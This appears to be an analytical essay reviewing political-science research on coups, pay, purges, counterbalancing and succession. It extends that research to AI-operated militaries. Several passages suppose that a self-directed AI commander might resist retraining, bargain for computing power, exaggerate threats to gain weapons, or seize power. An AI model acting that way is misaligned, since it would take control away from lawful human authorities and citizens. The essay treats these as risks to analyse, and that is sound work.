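*Grist to the mill of subversion* (Gläßel, González and Scharpf, 2020) points to a different mechanism. The paper studies governments fighting insurgents between 1950 and 2005, and finds that strikes raised the risk of a coup but demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks didn't. If any visible unrest were enough to coordinate officers, demonstrations should have raised the risk too. Gläßel and colleagues argue that officers see both strikes and peaceful demonstrations as signs that the rebels are winning over the population, but that strikes also cost business owners money, which gives the officers powerful allies. In Argentina, officers and business leaders worked together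 before the 1976 coup. In Venezuela in the mid-1960s, insurgents failed to mobilise workers, business leaders didn't back a takeover, and officers stayed in their barracks despite considerable protest.

Members of the elite may also stage a coup to head off a revolution. In the model that Dorsch and Maarek (2015) set out in *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies*, citizens can't see whether their ruler is good or bad, so they judge him by the economy. Suppose half of all rulers are good and a slump is three times as likely under a bad one. After a slump, the probability that the ruler is good falls to

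$$\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times3}=0.25$$

If citizens revolt whenever their estimate drops below 0.3, the elite can save itself by replacing the ruler. The citizens know nothing about the new ruler, so their estimate returns to 0.5. Dorsch and Maarek cite Egypt in 2013 and Burkina Faso in 2014, where coups followed mass protests and calmed them at least for a while. They use an instrumental variable for unrest in sub-Saharan Africa and conclude that unrest causes coups. That result fits their model, but it would also fit Casper and Tyson's.

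These elites would still fear a revolution if machines did the soldiers' work, but they might fear it less, because an obedient AI force would defend the ruler against a crowd if he ordered it to. They would then have less reason to sacrifice him and would find it harder to do so.

Civil war provides better evidence about motives. Bell and Sudduth (2015), in *The causes and outcomes of coup during civil war*, found that about one in four coup attempts happens during a civil war. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, reports that war raises the likelihood of an attempt by about 82 per cent. But wartime attempts are significantly less likely to succeed, which suggests that war doesn't encourage coups mainly by giving plotters a better opportunity.

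Bell and Sudduth suggest that war makes life worse for officers and soldiers, so they will attempt a coup with a lower chance of success. In the earlier example, if war lowered the value of the status quo from 2 to −2, the officers would need only a 33 per cent chance of success to act, instead of 56 per cent. This also fits their finding that the risk of a coup attempt is higher when the rebels are strong. Causation may also run the other way. Powell finds that efforts to prevent coups increase the risk of civil war, so some countries may have both civil wars and coup attempts because their rulers already feared the army.

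Officers who commanded automated units from a safe distance would suffer less from the fighting, but they could still expect prison or worse if the rebels won. An obedient AI force would have no such fears. A self-directed AI force might act as the officers would if defeat threatened its goals, for example because the rebels planned to shut it down.

### Two presidents, one army

Belkin and Schofer treated legitimacy and a strong civil society as structural protections against coups. But "legitimacy" can mean an officer's belief that a leader has the right to command, citizens' readiness to resist a usurper, or legal clarity about who commands. In a settled democracy, all three usually favor the same person, so it is hard to separate their effects in a regression.

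After a disputed election, the electoral commission might declare one candidate president while the constitutional court declares the other. Both candidates could then take the oath, and each could order the army to arrest his rival.

If a court and a commission disagree during a political crisis, a human army may split according to which one its officers trust. A colonel who trusts the court must still persuade his majors and sergeants, some of whom may trust the commission. If he commanded obedient AI units instead, his opinion alone could decide what the whole brigade did. The outcome might then depend on the beliefs of the few officers whose units were closest to the capital.

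Citizens could still resist if they knew that enough others would join them. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013) model an election result as a public signal that lets citizens coordinate, either to hold mass protests against a leader who won't step down or to support him. Two contradictory results would be a poor signal. Free media could also help citizens organise. In the model in *Media freedom in the shadow of a coup*, well-informed citizens may protest to restore a ruler after a palace coup. But people don't always defend the elected leader. In Niger in 2023, demonstrators supporting the coup outnumbered earlier protesters who wanted President Bazoum back, according to the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature*. A crowd might persuade human officers to change sides, but an obedient AI force would respond only if its rules made public support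 a factor.

If two people claimed the presidency, an AI-operated military instructed to obey the president would depend mostly on the law to determine which one to obey. If its designers had made a court the final authority, a ruling could end the dispute within minutes, and the loser would have no troops to appeal to. Anyone who could coerce the judges or forge their ruling would then control the army. The systems could instead refuse to obey either claimant until the dispute was settled, but this might leave the police as the strongest force in the capital.

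An obedient AI force would have no difficulty identifying who has legal authority over it in a dictatorship with one undisputed ruler, but a disputed election result in a democracy might paralyse it. A forecaster would therefore learn more from a country's rules for settling disputes over who governs than from its score on a democracy index.

If two people claimed the presidency, a self-directed AI force could choose the one who better served its own goals. Each claimant would have a reason to offer the AI commanders what they wanted, such as more computing power or a promise not to retrain them, and the winner could present the result as lawful. Researchers might not agree that a coup had occurred, because they would first have to decide which claimant was the sitting executive.

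## Military budgets, pay and purges

For centuries, rulers have offered armies rewards in return for their support. Roman emperors gave money to their guards and troops for help against rivals and the Senate, and the businesses that the Egyptian and Syrian armies run may be the modern equivalent (The American Prospect, 2012). Rulers can also remove officers they distrust. In the extreme bounds analysis by Gassebner and colleagues, purges robustly predict more coups, but no measure of military spending robustly predicts either more or fewer.

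### The price of loyalty

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, model an army whose loyalty has a price. A rich elite governs and wants to keep the poorer majority from taking power and taxing it. An army can repress the majority, but it can also overthrow the elite. Soldiers who attempt a coup lose that year's wage. If they succeed, they tax as much as they can and keep the proceeds. If they fail, the country becomes a democracy, which disbands the army and sends them back to ordinary work. They stay loyal to the elite if their wage *w* satisfies

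$$w \ge \beta\,[\gamma w_M + (1-\gamma)a]$$

Here *β* is the weight soldiers give to next year's income compared with this year's, *γ* is the chance that a coup succeeds, *w*<sub>M</sub> is what soldiers would pay themselves if they held power, and *a* is what an ordinary worker gets in a democracy, including public services.

A new democracy that inherits the army has to pay more. Its voters have no use for soldiers whose job was to repress them, so the soldiers expect it to disband them as soon as it can, and they ignore any promise of good pay in later years. The government must compensate them immediately for all the years of power they would give up:

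$$w \ge \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\gamma\,(w_M - a)$$

Suppose *β* is 0.9, soldiers in power would pay themselves 10, and an ordinary worker gets 2.

| Chance that a coup succeeds | Wage that keeps soldiers loyal to the elite | Wage that keeps them loyal to a new democracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.52 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 3.96 | 21.6 |

The democracy can't pay each soldier 21.6, because its highest possible tax revenue comes to only 10 per soldier. In this example, it can afford their loyalty only if a coup has less than about a 14 per cent chance of success. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a democracy always pays if it can, because a coup disrupts production and may bring in a regime that taxes heavily and provides no public services.

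The elite can avoid the problem by having no army and accepting democracy. It will pay for an army only if the tax needed to fund it is less than *β* times the tax a democracy would impose. If *β* is 0.9 and a democracy would tax incomes at 30 per cent, an army that needed a tax of 27 per cent or more wouldn't be worth having, even if its repression never failed. Democracies tax the rich more where incomes are more unequal, so the elite in a fairly equal society has little reason to build an army. Acemoglu and colleagues point to Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949. Around that time it had about 11 agricultural workers per farm, compared with 38 in El Salvador and 48 in Guatemala, where the army set up dictatorships. But a civil war had just shattered Costa Rica's forces, which probably made them easier to abolish.

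In the basic model, the elite never keeps an army without paying for its loyalty, because it would be better off with no army. In an extension of the model, the elite sometimes does so. It is in danger only in some years, and it must set the soldiers' pay before it knows which. If repression often fails in the dangerous years, and those years are neither too rare nor too common, the elite keeps the army, doesn't buy its loyalty and accepts an occasional coup. Buying loyalty would mean paying every year for protection that the elite needs only sometimes and that often fails.

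Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, also study governments that know a strong army may turn against them. As McMahon and Slantchev (2015) summarise the argument in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, a ruler facing severe conflict over public spending can't credibly promise the wage that would keep an army of the ideal size loyal. The ruler therefore chooses a smaller army that won't attempt a coup, and accepts a weaker defence.

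McMahon and Slantchev object that coups never happen in this model, so it can't explain real ones. They also doubt that a new democracy would stop paying its soldiers, since it couldn't disband them overnight and would still face the risk of a coup. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the government reforms the army in a single step, after which the soldiers are powerless. Their critics' second objection is a good one when reform takes years, because the soldiers could punish a broken promise while they still had their weapons.

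A foreign enemy can make promises to the army more credible, because a democracy that needs soldiers for defence has a reason to keep them. It may also make a coup less attractive. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who seizes power must then deal with the enemy himself. He stays loyal if

$$q(p-b) \le c$$

where *p* is the chance that his coup succeeds, *q* is the chance that his army defeats the enemy, *b* is the value of his present privileges as a share of the value of ruling, and *c* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose *p* is 0.75, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2. Against a weak enemy, with *q* at 0.75, the left side is 0.34 and he attempts a coup. Against an enemy strong enough to lower *q* to a third, it is 0.15 and he stays loyal. The ruler is in most danger when she overestimates the enemy and gives a large army to a general who knows better.

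### What the data show about spending

Military spending can affect coups in several ways, and the usual measures mix them. The total budget includes wages and weapons, and the same total can pay a few soldiers well or many badly. Spending per soldier is closer to pay, but it also rises when an army buys tanks. The growth rate of the budget shows whether soldiers have recently gained or lost. None of the three reaches the score of 0.90 that Gassebner and colleagues require of a robust predictor:

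| Measure | Score, region fixed effects | Score, country fixed effects | Share of regressions in which it is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total military spending | 0.67 | 0.68 | 28% and 40% |
| Spending per soldier | 0.73 | 0.64 | 5% and 6% |
| Growth of spending in the previous year | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.07% and 5% |

In the average estimate, higher total military spending goes with slightly fewer coups under region fixed effects but slightly more under country fixed effects.

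Earlier studies give some support to the idea that better-funded soldiers are more loyal. Gassebner and colleagues list six studies of spending per soldier. In five, higher spending is associated with fewer coups, but only Bell's result is statistically significant. The six also cover many of the same countries and years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across six separate samples would be.

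One of the five is Powell's 2012 study of 4,695 country-years between 1961 and 2000. Gassebner and colleagues report that neither spending per soldier nor budget growth has a significant effect on coup attempts in the study, and that the sign for growth is unstable. Countries with larger armies had significantly fewer attempts. Powell maintained that the characteristics of the military matter more than economic conditions. For attempts, the evidence for this comes from army size and military rule, and the spending results do little to support it.

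Budget cuts are the change in spending most likely to give officers a grievance, but none of the 42 studies that Gassebner and colleagues reviewed lists cuts as a separate variable. The nearest substitute is the budget's growth rate. On their average estimate with region fixed effects, halving the military budget would lower the monthly risk of a coup by 0.02 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.09. Taken literally, this means that even a drastic cut would barely change the risk. But the regression fits one straight line through cuts and increases, so a cut must have exactly the opposite effect to an equal increase. Soldiers who take increases for granted might still rebel over a cut, and if budgets grow in most years, the line would mainly reflect how soldiers respond to increases.

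### Why frightened rulers hide the effect of pay

Rulers who fear a coup have the most reason to raise military pay, and this can hide the benefit of paying more. Suppose that high pay halves the yearly risk of a coup, from 2 to 1 per cent in calm years and from 10 to 5 per cent in tense years. Over 100 calm years and 100 tense ones, rulers pay well in 20 of the calm years and 80 of the tense ones. The average risk is then 4.2 per cent in the years of high pay and 3.6 per cent in the years of ordinary pay, so high pay appears to increase the risk.

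| | Tense years | Calm years | Expected coups | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pay | 80 | 20 | 4.2 | 4.2% |
| Ordinary pay | 20 | 80 | 3.6 | 3.6% |

A researcher who couldn't tell tense years from calm ones would conclude that high pay slightly raises the risk of a coup. Controlling for riots, strikes and past coups helps only to the extent that these reflect the ruler's fears, and a ruler may be responding to rumours that no dataset records.

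Coups also raise military spending, especially when they succeed, according to Leon's 2014 study *Loyalty for sale?* as summarized by Gassebner and colleagues. Their own measure of total spending is annual and, as they describe it, has no lag, so it can include increases that followed a coup in the same year. Both problems make high spending look more dangerous than it is, so higher spending could still reduce the risk of coups despite the weak results.

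The theory also predicts a weak association between pay and coups. If the loyalty condition is right, coups happen when soldiers are paid less than it takes to keep them loyal, and that amount is higher where a coup is easier or power is worth more. A well-paid army in a country where one brigade can take the capital may therefore be less loyal than a badly paid army in a country where no coup could succeed. Researchers can't observe how much pay loyalty requires, so a regression on wages alone can't show whether an army is underpaid in this sense.

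### Purges

In Gassebner and colleagues' regressions, a purge is associated with a rise of about 0.45 percentage points in the monthly risk of a coup, almost as large as the rise associated with a government crisis. The result is significant in 76 per cent of their regressions with region fixed effects and 83 per cent of those with country fixed effects. Their data on purges come from a general archive of political events, which also records riots and strikes, so the data may not closely match dismissals of officers. Bove and Rivera, whose study is one of the 42, also found significantly more coups where there were purges, using 3,333 country-years from 1950 to 2004.

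The positive association between purges and coups could arise because purges provoke coups or because rulers purge when they suspect a plot. But Sudduth argued in 2017 that dictators purge when the risk of a coup is low. A ruler who knows that a purge could provoke his officers has good reason to wait until they are too weak to respond. If most rulers wait, purges should appear safer in the data than they are, which makes the association harder to explain.

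Annual data may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. A failed coup exposes the plotters and scatters their allies, so the ruler may purge the army soon afterwards because nobody can stop him. The purge then takes place when the risk is low, but it appears to predict the attempt because both fall in the same year. Researchers who knew the date of each purge could check this by comparing the number of coup attempts in the months before and after it.

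A purge can give officers a motive for a coup while also making one less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, success was worth 10 to a group of officers, failure −8 and the status quo 2. Suppose that being purged would be as bad for them as a failed coup:

| Officers' expected chance of being purged | Value of the status quo | Lowest chance of success that would persuade them |
|---|---|---|
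| 0% | 2 | 56% |
| 30% | −1 | 39% |
| 60% | −4 | 22% |

If officers think they have a 60 per cent chance of being purged, the ruler is safe only if the purge has reduced a coup's chance of success below 22 per cent. Arresting a few suspects may frighten the other officers without weakening them much. Removing, in one night, everyone who commands troops near the capital could leave nobody able to stage a coup. Purges are most dangerous to the ruler when officers learn of them early, as Idi Amin did while he still had soldiers to command. A purge can also win the ruler supporters, because the officers who fill the vacant posts owe him their promotion and may lose it if he falls.

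Rulers may replace able officers with loyal but less competent ones. McMahon and Slantchev think this is usually a mistake, because a ruler has to pay for an army's resources but not for its officers' competence. They argue that she would do better to appoint capable officers and give them a smaller army.

### Fewer people to pay

Pay and purges would still matter in an automated force commanded by officers, but they would affect fewer people. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' condition, a ruler still could not buy loyalty very cheaply, because fewer people would divide the same proceeds of power after a coup and each would get a larger share.

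Suppose a military regime could raise 1,000 in taxes. After a successful coup, 100 soldiers would get 10 each, as in the earlier example. If a coup had a 10 per cent chance of success, each soldier would need a wage of 2.52 to stay loyal, for a total of 252. Now suppose machines replace 90 of the soldiers, and ignore what those 90 would earn elsewhere. Each of the remaining ten could expect 100 from a successful coup and would need a wage of 10.62 to stay loyal, for a total of 106. Replacing 90 per cent of the soldiers would therefore cut the ruler's wage bill by less than 60 per cent. If the smaller group also found it easier to conspire, and its chance of success rose to 30 per cent, the total would be 283, more than the ruler had paid the original army.

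A ruler could also purge these officers faster. Revoking an officer's access to his machines might take seconds, whereas Amin had time to use his troops. But a technician who can revoke access may also be able to transfer it to someone else, so the ruler would have to keep the technicians loyal too.

An obedient AI force would have no pay to lose and no purge to fear, so cutting its budget or replacing its commanders would not give it a grievance. The officials and engineers who could change whom it obeys would still care about their salaries and their freedom, but military budgets would show very little about either. If nobody could redirect the force, Acemoglu and colleagues' model implies that the elite would have less reason to accept democracy, because they would pay for the machines but nothing extra for loyalty. Repression would therefore be worthwhile for them in more countries. Low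 coup risk in such a country would not show that its citizens were content with their government.

### Retraining as a purge

If a government retrains or replaces a self-directed AI commander, the AI may not respond as a human officer would to a purge. That response depends on several conditions that people usually meet but machines may not.

A purged officer loses something he values, such as his career or his life. An AI commander would lose something only if it had aims that lasted beyond its current task and that retraining would frustrate. If it cared only about carrying out today's orders, it would not care what ran on its hardware tomorrow. If it wanted a border to stay closed, it might accept replacement by another system with the same aim but resist retraining that changed the aim. Unlike a human officer, who would prefer re-education to execution, such a system might prefer deletion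 to retraining, because a retrained commander might work against its earlier goals. Researchers have begun to test how current AI systems behave when threatened with replacement.

The commander would also have to learn of the plan and be able to act before its government carried it out. Engineers might retrain it without warning, or cut its power from a system it couldn't reach. But if it handled the defence ministry's messages, it might learn of the plan before most of the ministry's staff.

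Retraining might also be less effective than a purge at breaking up a conspiracy. A purge of human officers divides them into those who lose their posts and those who gain from the vacancies. If all the AI commanders were copies with the same aims, a plan to retrain them would threaten all of them equally, and none would gain from another's removal. Retraining only half would warn the other half, which would still have the same motive. The government would have to retrain all of them at once, or use systems with different aims and accept that some might be no more loyal.

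### Computing power as pay

A government could secure the loyalty of AI commanders by offering them more computing power only if they wanted it, either for its own sake or because it helped them achieve something else. A system that wanted to solve as many mathematical problems as possible might always want more, while one whose goal was already secure might have no use for an extra data centre.

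Even then, computing power would differ from a salary because it might make an AI commander both more satisfied and more capable. A ruler can give a general a house without making his army stronger. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general who faces a weak enemy attempts a coup when his privileges are worth 0.3. Raising their value to 0.5 lowers the left side of the condition to 0.19, below the cost of 0.2, so he stays loyal. If the same increase also doubled an AI commander's effective strength, its chance of winning either fight would rise from 75 to 86 per cent. The left side would then be 0.31, and the AI would attempt a coup despite having received more.

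The government would also have to make a promise that the commanders believed. A government that had lost control of its AI commanders would probably want to retrain them as soon as it could, so a promise not to would be no more credible than the new democracy's promise to keep its soldiers. The one-off payment needed to keep the commanders loyal depends heavily on *β*, which measures how much they care about the future. Suppose a coup has a 10 per cent chance of success, ruling is worth 10 a year to the commanders, and retraining leaves them with nothing they value. The payment would have to be 1 if *β* is 0.5, 9 if it is 0.9, and 99 if it is 0.99.

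No government in that position could use rewards to prevent a coup by AI commanders with long-term aims that retraining would destroy, unless the coup was almost certain to fail. Small rewards would be enough for commanders with short-term or easily satisfied aims, and commanders that gave enough weight to lawful authority would need none. Past budgets and purges are evidence of how human officers responded to human rewards and fears, so they can't be used to predict which kind of commander a particular system would be.

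## Rival forces and the internal structure of the military

A ruler who can't be sure of buying the army's loyalty can keep other armed forces to fight it. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the soldiers and each other. By Quinlivan's count, Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power in November 1970 and was still president when Quinlivan wrote, almost thirty years later.

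A parallel army is a form of counterbalancing, which means keeping armed units that could resist a coup outside the regular military. Counterbalancing seems to work purely by reducing the opportunity for a coup, because a brigade outside the palace, if it fights, is an obstacle to any attacker, human or machine.

### Counting rival forces

Researchers usually measure counterbalancing by the effective number of ground forces. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, calculate it as

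$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

where *s*<sub>j</sub> is the share of a country's ground-combat personnel who serve in organisation *j*. If one army has all the troops, *N* is 1. If an army has 60 per cent and a national guard has 40 per cent, *N* is 1/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.9. Two equal forces give exactly 2.

The formula does not account for where the troops are. A palace guard with 5 per cent of the personnel raises *N* only to 1.1, although it may be the only force that could stop a coup in time. Böhmelt and colleagues also acknowledge that a country may divide its forces for reasons unrelated to coups.

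The measure counts people, so automation would make it misleading. Suppose the army in the 60/40 example replaced nine tenths of its soldiers with machines and lost no strength. *N* would fall from 1.9 to 1.3, as if the guard dominated the country.

### Fewer attempts or fewer successes

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by creating barriers to coordination between the forces. Counterbalancing didn't reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Jin, in *Coup-proofing*, reports the same pattern in De Bruin's 2020 work.

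Other researchers disagree about which stage of a coup rival forces affect. *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster 2015) found a U-shaped relationship between military division and coup attempts from 1975 to 1999. The risk of an attempt falls until the military is divided into about two equally strong forces, and may rise again with further division. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (Powell 2012) concluded that counterbalancing works, but *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) points out that this result depends on the measure used.

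| Study | Measure | Attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Security forces that counterbalance the military | No fewer, and more after a new force appears | Lower |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Division into rival forces | Lowest at about two equal forces | No robust effect |
| Powell | Effective number of forces | No effect | No effect |
| Powell | Paramilitary troops relative to the army | Fewer | Lower |

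Part of the disagreement may come from how plotters respond to a rival force. Suppose half of all plots have a 60 per cent chance of success and half have a 90 per cent chance, and that plotters act only if their chance is above 56 per cent. All of them go ahead, and 75 per cent succeed. A rival force then cuts every plot's chance by 20 points. Members of the weaker plots, which now have a 40 per cent chance, abandon them, and the stronger plots succeed 70 per cent of the time. The number of successful coups falls by more than half, but the success rate falls only from 75 to 70 per cent. A researcher would find a large effect on the number of attempts and almost none on whether attempts succeed, as Böhmelt and Pilster did.

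De Bruin's results need another explanation, because plotters who foresaw resistance should attempt fewer coups. Plotters may underestimate the resistance, or the rival force may also give them a motive. In the earlier example, officers with a status quo worth 5 needed a 72 per cent chance of success, so a 70 per cent chance wasn't enough. If a new guard threatens their budget and prestige and lowers the value of their status quo to 2, they need only 56 per cent. Their chance is still 70 per cent until the guard is ready to fight, so they have a reason to act before then. The timing of such reforms therefore matters, and *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines whether a failed coup gives dictators a chance to divide their forces without retaliation.

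### Why protected rulers can look vulnerable

Rulers who fear a coup are more likely to set up rival forces, which can make those forces look harmful in the data even when they reduce the risk. The same bias can hide the benefit of military pay. Suppose a guard halves the yearly risk in a vulnerable country from 10 to 5 per cent. That country still has five times the risk of a stable one at 1 per cent, whose ruler saw no need for a guard. Baker and colleagues gave this explanation for their odd result on coup-proofing.

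There is good evidence that fear of coups leads rulers to divide their forces. In a comparison cited by Sudduth, Saddam Hussein feared a coup during Iraq's war with Iran and created paramilitary organisations, while North Vietnam's leaders felt safer during their war with the United States and relaxed their political control of the army. Böhmelt and colleagues found that rulers also copy counterbalancing from countries with a similar history of coups. But Jin notes that other studies find more coup-proofing when the risk is low, perhaps because rulers who fear a coup are afraid to provoke their officers. In that case, rival forces would look more effective than they are, rather than less effective.

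*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became rarer but that rulers' risk of falling to one during their longer time in office remained high. A lower yearly risk can add up to a similar total risk over a longer rule. For example, a ruler who faces a 12 per cent yearly risk for five years has a 47 per cent chance of at least one coup, about the same as the 46 per cent chance for a ruler who faces a 4 per cent yearly risk for fifteen years.

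### Armies built on ethnic loyalty

Rulers also try to make the regular army loyal by filling it with members of their own ethnic group. Early cross-national studies found little consistent link between ethnicity and coups. *The Ethnic Army and the State* (Harkness, 2016) argues that ethnic politics is nevertheless critical in Africa when colonies become independent and when dictatorships become democracies. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies summarises Harkness's work as showing that coup attempts were four times as likely where early leaders built ethnic armies. ADF (2020) reports her finding that, in countries with such armies, the risk of a coup rises from under 20 per cent to almost 90 per cent when an election brings in a leader from outside the army's ethnic group. These percentages are too high to be yearly risks and probably refer to the whole change of leader.

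The danger comes from an ethnic mismatch between the army and the government. Lindemann, in *The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance*, compares Zambia with Uganda and argues that countries are most likely to avoid coups when both institutions favour the same group or both are balanced. McMahon and Slantchev's condition for a general's loyalty shows why an election can matter. A general whose privileges were worth 0.5 stayed loyal in the earlier example with a weak enemy. If he expects a president from another group to cut them to 0.2, the left side of the condition rises from 0.19 to 0.41, well above the cost of 0.2, and he attempts a coup. Only his disposition has changed, since his troops are no stronger than before.

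Automation could let a much smaller ethnic group control a country. Quinlivan calculated that Syria's Alawites, about 12 per cent of the population, could supply fewer than 14 men aged 20 to 39 per 1,000 Syrians even if every one joined the security forces. Keeping order during an internal conflict can take 20 per 1,000. A community needs more than 70,000 people to supply the young men for a single division of about 10,000 troops. Rulers from small groups have therefore had to arm outsiders. With machines, a ruler might need only a few hundred trusted people. An AI system has no ethnic group, but the people who command or maintain it do, so data on the ethnic composition of the army's remaining staff would be of little use to a forecaster unless they covered the engineers.

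### Generals, colonels and lieutenants

Rank affects whether a coup succeeds because officers want to join the winning side. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, treats a coup as a coordination problem in which each officer tries to guess what the others will do. Generals can call a meeting and present the takeover as already settled. Colonels usually have to seize a broadcasting station to create the same impression, and junior soldiers find it hardest to convince anyone. Singh finds that coups led from the top succeed most often and those led from the bottom least often.

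Rival forces can stop a coup or carry one out, and Gabon has seen both. In 2019, forces that normally answer to the interior ministry played a crucial part in stopping a coup attempt by Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, according to Jin. In 2023, General Brice Oligui Nguema, who commanded the presidential guard that was meant to prevent coups, removed the president who had survived the 2019 attempt. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that privileged units are especially dangerous when a new leader threatens their position, and that this probably explains two coups in Burkina Faso.

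If officers commanded an automated force, a lieutenant with access to enough machines might have as much firepower as a general. He would still need other officers to accept him, so rank would keep some of its value. In a force of obedient AI systems, formal rank would matter less than the ability to change whom the systems obey, and a junior technician might have that ability. If AI commanders directed themselves, rank among them would matter only if the others treated a senior commander's decision as a reason to follow it.

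### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to seize it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and it implies that a dangerous enemy, by forcing the ruler to build a bigger army, also raises the risk of a coup. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, however, a strong enemy keeps the general loyal, because he would inherit it after a coup. The enemy's strength must be at least

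$$T^* = \frac{m}{c}\left(\frac{m}{m+1} - b - c\right)$$

Here *m* is the strength of his army compared with the ruler's own guard, which has a strength of 1. With his privileges *b* still at 0.3 and the cost of a coup *c* at 0.2, the ruler might consider these two armies:

| Army's strength | Enemy of strength 2 | Enemy of strength 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Loyal, 51% chance of victory | Loyal, 26% chance of victory |
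| 4 | Coup | Loyal, 40% chance of victory |

A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can choose the largest army that will stay loyal, so no coups occur. If only the general knows the enemy's strength, the ruler must choose between a weak defence and the risk of a coup. AI commanders that analysed most of the intelligence could widen this gap in knowledge. An obedient AI force would have no motive to exploit this gap, but a self-directed one might exaggerate the threat to obtain more weapons.

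Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by failing to defend him against a rebellion or popular uprising. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so its officers may see little reason to defend him. Paine argues that only a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime makes such an army loyal. Coup data leave out this disloyalty because soldiers who refuse to defend a ruler haven't tried to seize power.

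Both arguments depend on what commanders expect to lose. An enemy wouldn't deter an AI commander from a coup if it didn't care about ruling afterwards. An AI commander also wouldn't fear a rebellion if it expected the rebels to keep it running, as they might if they needed an army. An obedient AI force would defend the ruler while it recognised his authority, but it might serve the rebels once that authority passed to them.

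Rulers can use counterbalancing to protect themselves from a strong army, but it weakens their defence. Sudduth describes how Iraq and Libya restricted joint training and communication between their forces, which then fought poorly. Powell (2017) adds that a ruler who fears a coup may refuse to send the forces protecting him out of the capital to fight rebels. AI systems might cooperate in battle without years of joint training, but the communication links they use to do so could also let them plan a coup, or let one attacker gain access to both forces.

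### Would the other machines resist?

De Bruin finds that rival forces work mainly by giving soldiers reasons to resist, so counterbalancing depends on motive as well as opportunity. A hostile guard is an obstacle to plotters, but its members must still choose to resist. Human guards have reasons to do so because they may lose their privileges or their lives if the army wins. Human officers who commanded two automated forces would still have those reasons.

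An obedient AI force has no privileges to protect, so it would resist only if its instructions told it to. It could then be a more reliable guard than a human one, because it wouldn't wait to see who was winning. But a second force adds protection only if whatever disables or subverts one force is unlikely to do the same to the other. If each fails to resist with probability *f*, and *r* is the correlation between their failures, the chance that neither resists is

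$$f^2 + r f(1-f)$$

Suppose there are two forces, and each has a 20 per cent chance (*f*) of failing to resist a coup. If the failures are independent, the chance that neither force resists is 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 12 per cent. If the forces always fail together, it is 20 per cent, the same as with a single force. The effective number of forces could be 2 in all three cases.

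Two forces from the same supplier would probably tend to fail together, because one stolen credential, faulty update or disloyal engineer could affect both. Buying from different suppliers would help only as far as the systems differed, and they might still share training data, chips or the network used to verify orders. Even entirely separate systems would fail together in a self-coup if both were instructed to obey the president. Guarding against that would require each force to answer to a different lawful authority, such as the president for one and the legislature for the other, but a dispute between those authorities could then set the two forces against each other.

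Self-directed AI forces from the same supplier might share aims as well as flaws. If both wanted the same outcome for the country, neither would have a reason to resist the other's coup, though identical systems could still be rivals if each wanted to keep itself in command. Using different suppliers would make shared aims less likely, but forces with different aims could still agree to divide power, as human armies and guards sometimes do. Creating a second force could also provoke the first, because a self-directed AI commander that expected the new rival to block its plans would have the same reason as human officers to act before the rival was ready.

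## Elections, leader tenure and succession

An army's ethnic make-up or the size of a palace guard may stay the same for decades, so neither can explain why a coup comes in one month rather than another. Elections, a ruler's death and a new ruler's first year in office are better candidates, because people expect power to change hands then. The extreme bounds analysis by Gassebner and colleagues cannot test this, because none of its 66 factors is an election date, a ruler's time in office or a rule of succession.

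### A ruler's first years

Researchers study when rulers lose power using the hazard rate, which is the share of rulers in office at the start of a period who lose power during it. If 1,000 rulers take office and coups remove 250 in the first year and 165 in the second, the hazard is 25 per cent in the first year and 22 per cent in the second, because only 750 rulers were left to remove. Rulers who die of natural causes also leave the count. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict*, therefore estimate a separate hazard for each way of leaving office.

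Earlier research found that leaders' risk of losing office falls the longer they have ruled. One explanation is that rulers consolidate their power. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who can use his position to take power from his ruling allies, who try to deter him by threatening a coup. The dictatorship is "contested" while this threat still restrains him, and "established" once he has gained so much power that it no longer does.

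The hazard would also fall over time if no ruler became safer but the weak ones were overthrown first. *An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover* (Gallego and Pitchik, 2003) models a dictator who depends on a small group of "kingmakers", such as exporters. When export prices fall, he has to pay more to keep them loyal, and below some price he chooses not to, so they overthrow him. Talented dictators can survive lower prices. Suppose half of the 1,000 rulers are talented, and each year a country's export price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Talented rulers are overthrown if the price drops below 10, and the others if it drops below 40.

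| Year in office | Rulers at the start of the year | Removed during the year | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| 2 | 750 | 165 | 22% |
| 5 | 393 | 59 | 15% |
| 10 | 199 | 21 | 11% |

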